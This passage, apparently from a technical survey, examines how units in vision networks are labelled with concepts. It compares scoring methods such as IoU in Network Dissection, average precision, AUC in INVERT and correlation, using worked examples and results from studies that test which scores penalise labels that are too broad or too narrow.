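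Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off on other grounds, reporting that changing it changes the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. This supports comparisons between networks, but it does not show whether a particular unit with an IoU of 0.05 deserves its label. According to the same critique, even the good matches reach only about 30%, and only a small fraction of units in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, score above 4%.

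The figures in the table hold only if the unit is active on about 0.5% of the scored pixels. The procedure sets the threshold on all of Broden but scores each concept only on images with labels of its type, where the unit's activation rate can be very different. For example, if texture images make up a tenth of all pixels and a unit for stripes is active only there, a rate of 0.5% overall becomes 5% on those images. The unit's maximum IoU for a texture that covers 12.5% of their pixels is then 0.40 instead of 0.04. A sparse autoencoder latent may instead be active on far fewer pixels than the table assumes. If it is active on only 0.05%, it cannot reach an IoU of 0.04 on any concept that covers more than 1.25%.

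The chance level also holds only if activity and concepts fall on the image independently, but photographs have a typical layout. If sky covers 10% of all pixels and always lies in the top quarter of the image, it fills 40% of that quarter. A unit that is active at random places in the top quarter, whatever they show, then gets an IoU of about 0.019 with "sky", which is four times the chance level but still below the cut-off.

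### What the threshold leaves out

The threshold of 0.5% discards most of a unit's activity, and other thresholds lead to other labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the share of active positions from 0.25% to 4% in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original paper. They found fewer object units when the share was smaller, and more units labelled as colours, textures and large regions when it was larger. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at the largest shares the best label for both was "brown".

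Zhou and colleagues conclude that the tight threshold shows what a unit specifically responds to. This is plausible because a horse unit and a painting unit differ in their highest activations. However, part of the change comes from the score itself. Broden gives every pixel one of 11 colours, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average. When the threshold keeps the top 0.5% of activations, the highest possible score is 0.055 for a colour with that coverage and 1.0 for an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels. When it keeps the top 4%, the highest possible score is 0.44 for the colour and 0.125 for the object. Loosening the threshold would therefore favour "brown" over "horse" even if the regions that activate the unit weakly were no browner than those that activate it most strongly.

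In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) divided all the activations of each of 512 units in a scene classifier into five ranges, from lowest to highest, and searched for the combination of up to three concepts that best matched each range. With human labels from ADE20K, the average IoU was 0.219 for the lowest range and fell steadily to 0.070 for the highest.

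Weak activity can score higher without having a clearer meaning. La Rosa and Gilpin note that when activity in the lowest range matches no concept, the search often returns "building", or "person" when a segmentation model supplies the labels. Chance overlap may explain this, because it produces a higher IoU when the range and the concept both cover many pixels. If a range covers half of all pixels and a concept covers 30%, the IoU from chance alone is 0.15/0.65 = 0.23. An IoU of 0.07 for a small, strongly active region can therefore be much better evidence than 0.22 for a large, weakly active one.

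### Coarse maps, small objects and wide receptive fields

A unit also gets a lower IoU when its map is too coarse to follow an object's outline. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 6 by 6 map is about 37 pixels wide and covers roughly 1,400 pixels. If a unit responds perfectly to a lamp of 10 by 10 pixels and the active region is one cell, the IoU for that lamp is at most 100/1,400 = 0.07. An object of fewer than 56 pixels cannot reach 0.04 on its own. With the 14 by 14 pixel patches that Mencattini and colleagues used, the limit for the same lamp is about 0.51. A low score for small objects may therefore reflect the size of the grid, and a comparison between layers with different grids partly measures the difference in grid size.

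Shrinking the mask to the coarse grid, as Baker does, only moves the error from the activation map to the mask.

Position errors also lower the IoU, especially for small objects. Zhou and colleagues warn that a unit's response may not be centred in its receptive field, which shifts the enlarged map by a few pixels. A shift of 4 pixels both across and down reduces a perfect IoU to 0.85 for a square object 100 pixels on a side, to 0.62 for one of 32 pixels, and to 0.14 for one of 8 pixels.

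Receptive fields are wider than grid cells, so a highlight on a dog's back may also depend on a lead or a strip of lawn just outside the highlight. The mask comparison uses only the highlight's location, so it would count this activity as a match for "dog".

*Concept-SAE* (2025) compares how well two methods separate faces from background, but leaves out the deeper layers of a ResNet because their features are "spatially fused". *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that some features in vision transformers are not localised at all, and warns that pictures of the most active patches can fail to explain them. In such cases, a feature may still represent an object even if its activation map matches the object's mask poorly.

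Convolutional networks keep some information about position even in their deepest convolutional layers, where researchers find the most units that match objects. Zhou and colleagues found that some units in ResNet and DenseNet match the outlines of buses and airplanes with an IoU above 0.25, which would be impossible if these layers had lost all information about position.

A unit with a modest IoU can still carry useful information about the image as a whole. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a unit in a scene classifier whose IoU with airplanes was only 0.09. They then applied a simple cut-off to the unit's highest value in each ImageNet picture to separate airliners and warplanes from everything else. The balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on airplanes and on other pictures, was 85.6%, far better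 than the 50% expected from guessing. As with the butterfly unit, though, false alarms far outnumber hits, because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the error rate were the same for both groups, 1,000 pictures would produce about 144 false alarms and fewer than two hits.

### What the units match in each layer

Bau and colleagues ran the procedure on all five convolutional layers of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet's objects. In both, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. The scene network had more detectors for high-level concepts.

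The unequal ceilings do not explain this pattern, because colours dominated the early layers even though the cut-off is harder to pass for colours than for small objects. A unit needs about 74% of its activity to fall on an average colour to pass, compared with 8% for an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels. The raw counts therefore probably understate the number of units that respond to colour, in both early and late layers.

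In 2020, Bau and colleagues examined VGG-16, a scene classifier with 13 convolutional layers, in more detail. They counted a unit as active at the top 1% of positions instead of 0.5%, and used a segmentation model to produce masks for 1,825 concepts. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer together matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 object classes but 25 parts, more parts than any other layer. The number of matched parts therefore peaks slightly earlier than the number of matched objects. This fits the idea that later layers combine parts into objects, but counts of matches cannot establish that they do.

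The order differs in a network that produces images. The same researchers examined a generator of kitchen pictures with 15 convolutional layers, comparing each unit's activity with the objects in the finished picture. Layer 5, in the middle, had the most matches, with 19 units matching objects and 41 matching parts. The later layers of a generator turn a plan of the scene into pixels, so it makes sense that object units appear well before the output.

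Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several scene and object classifiers by counting the different concepts their units matched, so six units for lamps add only one to the total. ResNet matched the most concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The researchers note that this measure is biased towards layers with more units, which have more chances to match something. Relative to the number of units, VGG came first. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues later applied the procedure to ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022). They found that object and scene detectors made up most of the matches in both.

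The training task also affects which concepts units match. AlexNets trained without human labels, for instance to colour grey photographs or solve jigsaw puzzles, had many texture units and relatively few object units. The colouring network, whose inputs had no colour, had almost no colour units. In AlexNet trained on scenes, object and part units began to appear in the fifth layer after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Some units changed what they matched during training, one from roads to cars and another from roads to airplanes, but the layer as a whole did not go through a stage of texture units before object and part units appeared.

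### How people rated the labels

Bau and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the automatic labels for units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. They compared these labels with descriptions that people had written for each unit in the earlier study of scene networks, using only units whose descriptions other workers had accepted. A worker saw 15 of the images that activated a unit most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and answered whether a phrase described most of them. The phrase was either the human description or the label from Network Dissection, and the worker did not know which.

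| Layer | Units in the test | Colour | Texture | Object | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

The table leaves out the smaller groups of materials, parts and scenes. Workers accepted 37% of the automatic labels at conv1 and 71% at conv5, compared with 82% and 91% of the human descriptions. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures match only a minority of the patterns in that layer.

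The result at conv5 also depends on the type of concept. Zhou and colleagues report that workers accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, where they accepted 96% of the human descriptions. For scene units, workers accepted slightly more of the automatic labels than of the human descriptions (86% against 81%), but there were only 21 such units. Some disagreements were about which description to prefer. For example, people wrote "horizontal lines" for a unit that the procedure labelled "crosswalk". A high IoU can support that label if most of the lines in Broden's street scenes are crosswalks, but the label would be a poor guide to how the unit responds to a striped shirt.

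These percentages may overstate how good the labels are, because they exclude the units that people could not describe. They exclude 62 of the 256 units at conv5, and the procedure may well have labelled some of those.

The test also covers only the most active images. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that ratings of these images alone cannot be used to distinguish a correct label from one that is too general. A worker would accept "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs. The IoU penalises this label, since every cat and horse adds to the union, but the ratings cannot be used to confirm that the penalty led to the right choice.

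In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) scored each unit's label by the correlation between the unit's activity and a model's judgements of which images contain the labelled concept. They used the full range of images in ImageNet's validation set. For units in a late layer of ResNet-50, labels from Network Dissection had an average correlation of 0.124, about half the 0.241 of the best method that also gives one concept per unit. For a vision transformer, the figures were 0.034 and 0.297.

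The comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage in two ways. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, which includes many animal species that have no label in Broden. For the transformer, the researchers also used only the class token, which has no position in the image, so they had to copy its single value to every pixel before computing an IoU. They suggest that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes, where Broden's concepts fit more closely.

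## Testing units on boxed regions and whole images

A unit that responds to every dog can still get a low IoU, because its map is too coarse to follow a dog's outline or because only the head activates it. Researchers can avoid this by testing whether the unit is more active in regions that contain a dog than in regions that don't, wherever in the region the activity falls. The hypothesis function then applies to a region r instead of a position, with h(r) = 1 for a box around a dog and 0 for a box around any other object. If a dataset has only class labels, each image is one region.

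### Ranking regions by activity

The unit still produces a grid of values for each region, and the researcher has to reduce this grid to one number, a step known as pooling. Max pooling keeps the highest value, and average pooling takes the mean. The researcher then sorts the regions by this number and checks how close to the top the dogs are. Here are six boxes with invented values:

| Box | Content | Highest activation | Mean activation |
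|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| B | cat | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| C | dog | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| D | sheep | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| E | dog | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| F | chair | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Sorting the boxes by their highest activation gives the order A, B, C, D, E, F. At each dog in the list, we compute the share of boxes so far that are dogs, and average precision is the mean of these shares. The dogs are first, third and fifth, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 = 0.76. Sorting by mean activation gives the order C, B, A, E, D, F. This puts the dogs first, third and fourth, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81.

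A perfect ranking scores 1. In a large set, a random ranking scores about the share of dogs in the set. In a set this small, it averages 0.65, so neither result is impressive.

Average precision needs no activation threshold, which removes one of the arbitrary choices behind IoU, but it depends on how common the concept is. If the set had ten boxes like B, ten like D and ten like F, the shares for the first ranking would be 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, and the average precision would fall from 0.76 to 0.43 even though the unit had not changed.

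### What one number hides

The maximum activation doesn't measure how much of an object a unit responds to. A unit that is active on a whole dog gets the same score as one that is active only on its nose if their peaks are equal. Similarly, *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) argues that training with average pooling encourages a network to find the full extent of an object, while training with max pooling encourages it to find just one distinctive part.

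Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, measured how much information max pooling removes. They trained classifiers on the activity of all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a network with AlexNet's design, first with the full 6 by 6 maps and then with only the highest value from each map. Mean average precision fell only from 65.6 to 62.5 out of 100 for naming the objects in a PASCAL picture, but from 47.6 to 25.4 for finding where the objects were. A pooled score can therefore be a fair test of whether activity indicates that a dog is present, but it is little help in judging whether the activity is on the dog.

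Taking the mean gives small objects low scores. If a small dog produces an activation of 9 in one cell of a 6 by 6 map and 0 in the others, the mean is 0.25. A picture with no dog ranks higher if it produces a faint activation of 0.5 in every cell, because its mean is 0.5.

A label for the whole image also can't show whether a unit responds to an object or to its usual surroundings. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for units that respond to the surroundings. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 that contributed most to the network's choice of that class. Workers saw the five images that activated each unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and judged whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 of the 1,160 pairs of class and unit, most workers chose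 a separate object or the background.

One of their examples of such a feature is fingers in pictures of Band-Aids. A unit that responds to fingers could have some of its strongest responses to these pictures and so pass a whole-image test as a Band-Aid unit. The 14% figure may not hold for all of ImageNet, since the researchers picked the classes on which several models were most and least accurate.

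Agrawal and colleagues say they used boxes in one of their measurements because boxes remove much of the background. Some background remains, though, and if most sheep stand on grass, most sheep boxes contain grass. A test that compares only boxes around objects also includes no empty lawns, so it can miss a unit's response to grass alone, which would be strong evidence against the label "sheep".

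### Single units on PASCAL's boxes

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether their network contained anything like a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one specific thing, such as one's grandmother. A unit's top images can't show whether it responds only to one thing, so they ranked all the objects by how strongly each unit responded to them. A true cat unit would respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else, which would give it a high average precision.

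One study recorded each unit's highest activation in each of the annotated object boxes in PASCAL VOC 2007, then used these activations to compute the unit's average precision for each of the dataset's 20 classes. It tested a network trained on ImageNet, and the same network after further training to detect PASCAL's objects. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had units that came close to ranking all of the class's boxes above the others. For most classes, even for the five best units, an activation threshold low enough to include a modest share of the class's boxes also included many boxes of other classes.

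The researchers then asked how many units it takes to recognise a class. They trained a linear classifier on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top few. The table shows how many units the ImageNet-trained network needed to reach 50% and 90% of the average precision it had with all 256.

| Class | Units for 50% | Units for 90% |
|---|---|---|
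| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

The result for "person" is partly due to how often people appear in PASCAL VOC. They are by far the most common objects in the dataset, so even a random ranking gets a fairly high average precision for them. Frequency doesn't explain the results for cats and bicycles. But even these classes needed 20 or more units to get close to full performance, so a single good unit holds only part of what the layer encodes about the class.

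This finding is milder than that of Gale and colleagues, who found no convincing object detectors in networks of the same kind, but their test was harder. A cat unit in PASCAL only has to respond more strongly to cats than to 19 other kinds of object, each already framed by a box. In the test by Gale and colleagues, a unit had to separate one ImageNet class from 999 others, some of them very similar, in pictures that also showed the object's surroundings.

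### Units and the parts of objects

A unit that fails as a horse detector may still respond to a part of the horse, such as the head or a leg. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested this with PASCAL-Part, from which they took 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. They fitted a box to each part's mask and treated every unit as a program for finding parts:

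1. Give the network the image region inside one object's box, for example a horse, with a little of its surroundings.
2. Treat every local peak in the unit's activation map as a detection, with the activation as its score.
3. Start from the peak's receptive field and adjust its position and shape with a formula fitted for that unit and part.
4. Count the detection as correct if its IoU with a box for the part is at least 0.4.
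5. Rank all detections by score and compute the average precision.

In the fifth layer, the receptive field covers most of the object, so it can't fit closely around an ear. Adjusting the box with the fitted formula in step 3 raised the mean average precision of the best unit for each part from 6.1 to 19.0 out of 100. The formula sets four properties of the box from the peak's position and the nine activations around it, which takes 44 fitted weights. The test therefore lies somewhere between checking an existing unit and training a probe.

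The next table shows the average precision of the best single unit in the first and fifth layers.

| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 |
| Cat ear | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| Person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 |

Units in the first layer respond to simple edges and colours, so a score of 73 for bottle bodies can't mean that one of them recognises bottles. The body fills most of a bottle's box, and a formula that enlarges every detection to about that size will often be right. This probably also explains part of the 0.7 correlation the researchers found between a part's size and its average precision. The scores for heads and wheels are better evidence, because they rise steeply from the first layer to the fifth.

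The researchers searched for the best combination of units for each part, which raised the mean average precision in the fifth layer from 19.0 with single units to 24.2. Using all 256 units at once lowered it to 9.2, because irrelevant units added false alarms. With the best combinations, 34 of the 105 parts had an average precision above 30, which the researchers call a generous cut-off. For 71 parts, the combination detected more than half of all instances, but often with many false alarms. The conditions were also favourable, because the network had been trained on the same images and step 1 excluded most of the background.

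Step 1 also hides a unit's responses to other kinds of object. In a separate experiment, for each unit and kind of object, two annotators looked at the ten images that activated the unit most. One unit responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. If it were tested only inside cow boxes, it could be mistaken for a unit for cow legs. On average, the annotators matched 7% of units to a part of a given kind of object. They found at least one unit for 59 of the 105 parts, compared with 34 in the test on boxes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the higher count to the small number of images, since a unit had to be consistent on only seven of its ten strongest examples.

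### Labelling units from class labels alone

Many datasets have neither masks nor boxes. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, a method that requires only a list of the concepts in each image. It reduces a unit's map to one number per image, by default the mean, and labels the unit with the concept that has the highest AUC.

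AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. In the example of six boxes sorted by highest activation, the dog ranks above the non-dog in 6 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Unlike average precision, AUC stays the same if every non-dog appears ten times.

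Bykov and colleagues used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories such as "truck". INVERT can also join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Narrow labels tend to score highest unless the researcher sets a minimum share of images that a label must cover. For one unit in a ResNet-18, the best formula with three concepts was "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images. With a minimum of 1%, the best formula covered a wide range of vehicles but excluded cars, and its AUC was 0.82.

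INVERT also tests whether the unit's activations differ between images with and without the concept by more than chance would explain. This test is useful, but it doesn't account for INVERT having picked the label as the best of more than a thousand. The search is a minor problem for ImageNet classes with 50 images each, where a unit unrelated to all 1,000 classes would typically reach a best AUC of only about 0.63. With ten images per class, it would reach about 0.8. A formula that covers only the image that activates the unit most always has an AUC of 1.

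To check the method against known answers, Bykov and colleagues applied it to the output units of ImageNet classifiers, each of which stands for one class. INVERT identified the right class for 73.2% of the units in ResNet-18, 82.2% in GoogLeNet and 86.9% in DenseNet-161. Network Dissection, using masks made from ImageNet's boxes, did so for 19% to 20%. The comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage because an output unit has a single value per image, and so no map to compare with a box. On the output maps of two segmentation models, the two methods performed almost equally, scoring 98.8% and 95.1% on one model and both scoring 95.2% on the other.

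For hidden units, the two methods often disagree. In the last block of layers of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, INVERT's labels had an average AUC of 0.90 but an average IoU of only 0.006. Network Dissection's labels averaged 0.84 and 0.058, respectively. INVERT labelled one unit in an earlier block "ocean", while Network Dissection labelled it "car". Bykov and colleagues prefer "ocean" because ocean scenes are among the images with the highest mean activation for this unit.

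But the IoU for "ocean" was 0, so the unit's strongest activity did not fall on areas labelled as ocean. The high means must come from weaker activity spread over the image or from activity outside the labelled area. One label may therefore describe where the unit's activity peaks, and the other which scenes activate it weakly all over.

A whole-image label also depends on which concepts are available. Another unit in a ResNet-18 matched "African chameleon" best until the researchers added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones. Its best label then became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

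In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) later tested INVERT's labels by generating images of each label and comparing the unit's activity on them with its activity on ordinary photographs. For 50 units in each network, the average AUC was 0.96 in a ResNet-50 but 0.73 in DINO ViT-S/8, a vision transformer trained without labels. A rival method that takes its labels from a vocabulary of 20,000 common English words scored 0.95 on both networks. Kopf and colleagues warn that scoring by AUC may favour INVERT, which chooses its labels by the same measure.

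### An airplane unit tested in two ways

A single unit can score very differently on different tests. For example, the airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found in a scene classifier had an IoU of only 0.09 but a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet. It is unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16. The network had learned to sort pictures into 365 kinds of scene, including airfields, hangars and runways, but none of its training labels was "airplane".

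The IoU measures how much the unit's active regions overlap with airplane masks in scene images, while the ImageNet test depends only on whether the unit's highest activation in a picture is above 23.4. A unit that is active only on an airplane's tail can therefore have a low IoU, because it misses most of the airplane, and still pass the ImageNet test if its peak on the tail is strong enough.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of airplane pictures that the unit flags and the share of other pictures that it leaves unflagged, so both groups count equally, however rare airplanes are. A unit that flagged nothing would be right on 99.8% of ImageNet's pictures, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The score of 85.6% is therefore good evidence that the unit's peak carries information about airplanes, even in pictures from a dataset the network was not trained on.

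The score does not show how many of the flagged pictures are airplanes, because Bau and colleagues report only the mean of the two rates, and different pairs of rates can have the same mean. To illustrate this, the table applies three hypothetical pairs with the same mean to ImageNet's validation set, which has 100 airplanes and 49,900 other pictures.

| Airplanes flagged | Other pictures flagged | Hits | False alarms | Share of flagged pictures that are airplanes |
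|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28.8% | 100 | 14,371 | 0.7% |
| 85.6% | 14.4% | 86 | 7,186 | 1.2% |
| 71.3% | 0.1% | 71 | 50 | 59% |

If both error rates were 14.4%, about 1.2% of the flagged pictures would be airplanes. That is six times their share of the dataset, but far less than most people would expect from an airplane detector. With equal numbers of airplanes and other pictures, the same error rates would make 85.6% of the flagged pictures airplanes. Bau and colleagues plot the unit's activations for such a set, with 1,000 pictures of each kind, so the plot doesn't show how rare airplanes are in ImageNet.

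Some of the false alarms may also be reasonable responses. Bau and colleagues count pictures from every ImageNet class except the two airplane classes as "other", including pictures from a separate class for wings. Since each picture has only one label, a response to an airplane in the background of a picture from another class also counts as an error.

Gale and colleagues use a closely related score, informedness, which is the sum of the two rates minus 1. Unit 150 scores 0.71. The butterfly unit that they refused to call a detector scored 0.82, and their best unit, also for Monarchs, scored 0.91. They tested only pictures that the network had classified correctly, which probably made the task easier. Even so, the two teams disagree mainly about what a detector is, because they classify units with similar scores differently.

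Gale and colleagues also looked at three units that had the highest IoU for buses in their networks. Pictures of buses activated these units more than other pictures did on average. But when Gale and colleagues counted the bus pictures among the 60 ImageNet pictures that activated each unit most, no unit reached the 75% that Zhou and colleagues had required, and at least one had no bus pictures among its 60.

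*Beyond SAEs* (2026) runs similar tests on learned directions in vision models, testing single directions on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on five other datasets. It chooses each direction using 50 training images per class, then scores it on the full validation or test set with every available negative example. Because each class is rare, the score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which falls when false alarms outnumber hits. Average precision approximates this area.

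What a high score means depends on the negative examples. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) tested latents from sparse autoencoders trained on DINOv2's activity, using only ten ImageNet classes. It scored them with F1, which is high only if a latent responds to most pictures of a class and few other pictures. For four classes, including the English springer, a breed of spaniel, some latents reached a perfect 1. But the springer is the only dog among the ten classes, so a latent that responded to every breed of dog would have scored just as well.

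## Which scores can tell a right label from a wrong one

The airplane unit has a low IoU but a good balanced accuracy, and INVERT and Network Dissection gave the same hidden unit different labels, "ocean" and "car". To decide which result to trust, we need to know whether each score drops when the label gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this for 18 scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

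The researchers first wrote all the scores in the same form. An activation vector a lists the unit's activation on every input, which can be a whole image or a single pixel. A concept vector c has a 1 for every input that shows the concept and a 0 for every other input, so it is the hypothesis function written out as a list. Each score is a function s(a, c) that returns one number. Some scores use the activations as they are. Others, including IoU, need each activation to be marked as active or inactive, so the researchers count a fixed share of the highest activations as active.

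### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

In their example, a dataset has six pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, in that order. A unit is active only on the first three, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Share of active pictures that show the concept | Share of concept pictures that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
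| Cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 0.50 |

The share of active pictures that show the concept is 100% for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't rule out a label that is too broad. The share of concept pictures that activate the unit is 100% for "pet", "dog" and "cat", so it can't rule out a label that is too narrow. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1, because IoU is lower when a label is too broad or too narrow.

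The paper's names for the two shares can mislead. If we treat the unit as a detector of the concept, the share of active pictures that show the concept is its precision, which is what Zhou and colleagues called it in their 75% rule. Oikarinen and colleagues instead treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so they call this share recall and the other precision. The same reversal affects AUC, balanced accuracy and average precision, each of which has two versions in the paper.

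### Deleting and adding labels

Two tests extend the pets example to any unit and any score. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many positive labels as before, which imitates a label that is too broad. If the original labels described the unit well, the altered ones describe it worse, so the score should fall.

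The researchers rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and counted any fall of more than 0.001. They ran the tests on units in eight settings, including final and hidden layers of image classifiers, units trained to recognise features of birds, and the final layers of two language models. They also simulated units that match a concept exactly. A score passed if it fell in more than 90% of cases in both tests, for real and simulated units alike.

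Several of the scores need a definition:

- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit and the labels agree.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares in the pets example. It equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.
- Mean activation difference is the unit's mean activation on inputs with the concept minus its mean on the rest.
- Correlation is (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄)/(σₐσ_c), where n is the number of inputs, ā and c̄ are the means, and σₐ and σ_c are the standard deviations. It is 1 if activity and labels rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.
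- Cosine similarity is Σ aᵢcᵢ divided by the lengths of the two vectors. It equals correlation if both vectors have a mean of 0.

The table shows how often the main scores fell for real units, averaged over the eight settings.

| Score | Fell after labels were deleted | Fell after labels were added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
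| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Share of active inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| Share of concept inputs that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 52.8% | 100% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy, as in the airplane test | 64.2% | 99.5% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
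| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
| Correlation on top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |

Of the 18 scores, five passed, eleven failed and two were borderline. Reversed AUC, which takes the active inputs as its target and ranks inputs by their labels, has the opposite weakness to INVERT's version. The reversed version fell in 95.0% of cases after deletions but in only 59.2% after additions.

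The version of the area under the precision–recall curve that passed is also reversed. The average precision that Agrawal and colleagues used, which ranks inputs by activation, was one of the borderline scores. It did well on real units (99.2% and 95.6%) but failed on simulated units whose concept was present in half of the inputs. For these units, doubling the number of positive labels marks nearly every input as positive, so any ranking gets a nearly perfect score. Object classes are rarely that common, so this failure matters little for the bounding-box tests.

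IoU and F1 did poorly only on the final layer of a scene classifier, where they fell in just 57% of cases after labels were deleted. This was probably because the threshold left the units active on very few images. If a unit is active on just one of 100 dog pictures, its IoU is 0.01. Deleting half of the labels raises the IoU to about 0.02 if that picture keeps its label and lowers it to 0 if it doesn't, so the IoU rises as often as it falls.

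### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failing scores work well when a concept is common but go wrong when it is rare. Suppose 50 of 50,000 pictures show the concept, as with a single class in ImageNet's validation set, and a unit has an activation of 1 on exactly those 50 and 0 on all others.

| Score | Correct labels | 25 labels deleted | 50 labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
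| AUC, as in INVERT | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy barely changes because there are still at least 49,900 pictures where the unit is inactive and the concept is unlabelled, and these count as agreement. AUC also barely changes after deletions. The pictures that lost their labels are only 25 of the 49,975 now counted as lacking the concept, so the labelled pictures still outrank nearly all the others. If the concept appeared in half of the pictures, deleting the same share of labels would lower AUC to 0.83. IoU and F1 ignore inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is unlabelled, so the number of such inputs doesn't affect them.

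Results for real units fit this explanation. Each bird feature appears in at least 5% of the pictures, and INVERT's version of AUC passed both tests for these units. The weakness also helps explain why INVERT tends to choose narrow labels unless the researcher sets a minimum coverage.

Sampling can cause the same problem for a score that otherwise passes. To reduce labelling, some studies of language models compute correlation only on a unit's top inputs and a few random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. If 50 of 50,000 inputs have wrongly gained a label, the random sample has only about a 2.5% chance of containing any of them. In the simulation with a concept this rare, the score fell in 2.7% of cases.

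Kopf and colleagues used both AUC and mean activation difference to test labels on generated images, and described the two as complementary. AUC is less sensitive to outliers, while the difference shows how strongly the unit responds. Neither reliably penalises a label for being too narrow. This is partly an advantage with generated images, because the ordinary photographs used for comparison may also contain the concept, and a score that ignores missing labels won't penalise the unit for responding to them. However, a high score can't show that "dog" is a better label than "spaniel".

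Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining scores that have opposite weaknesses. The harmonic mean of the two versions of AUC passed both tests in simulation, although it fell just short of 90% in the missing-labels test for the hidden units of a ResNet-50.

### Units whose function is known

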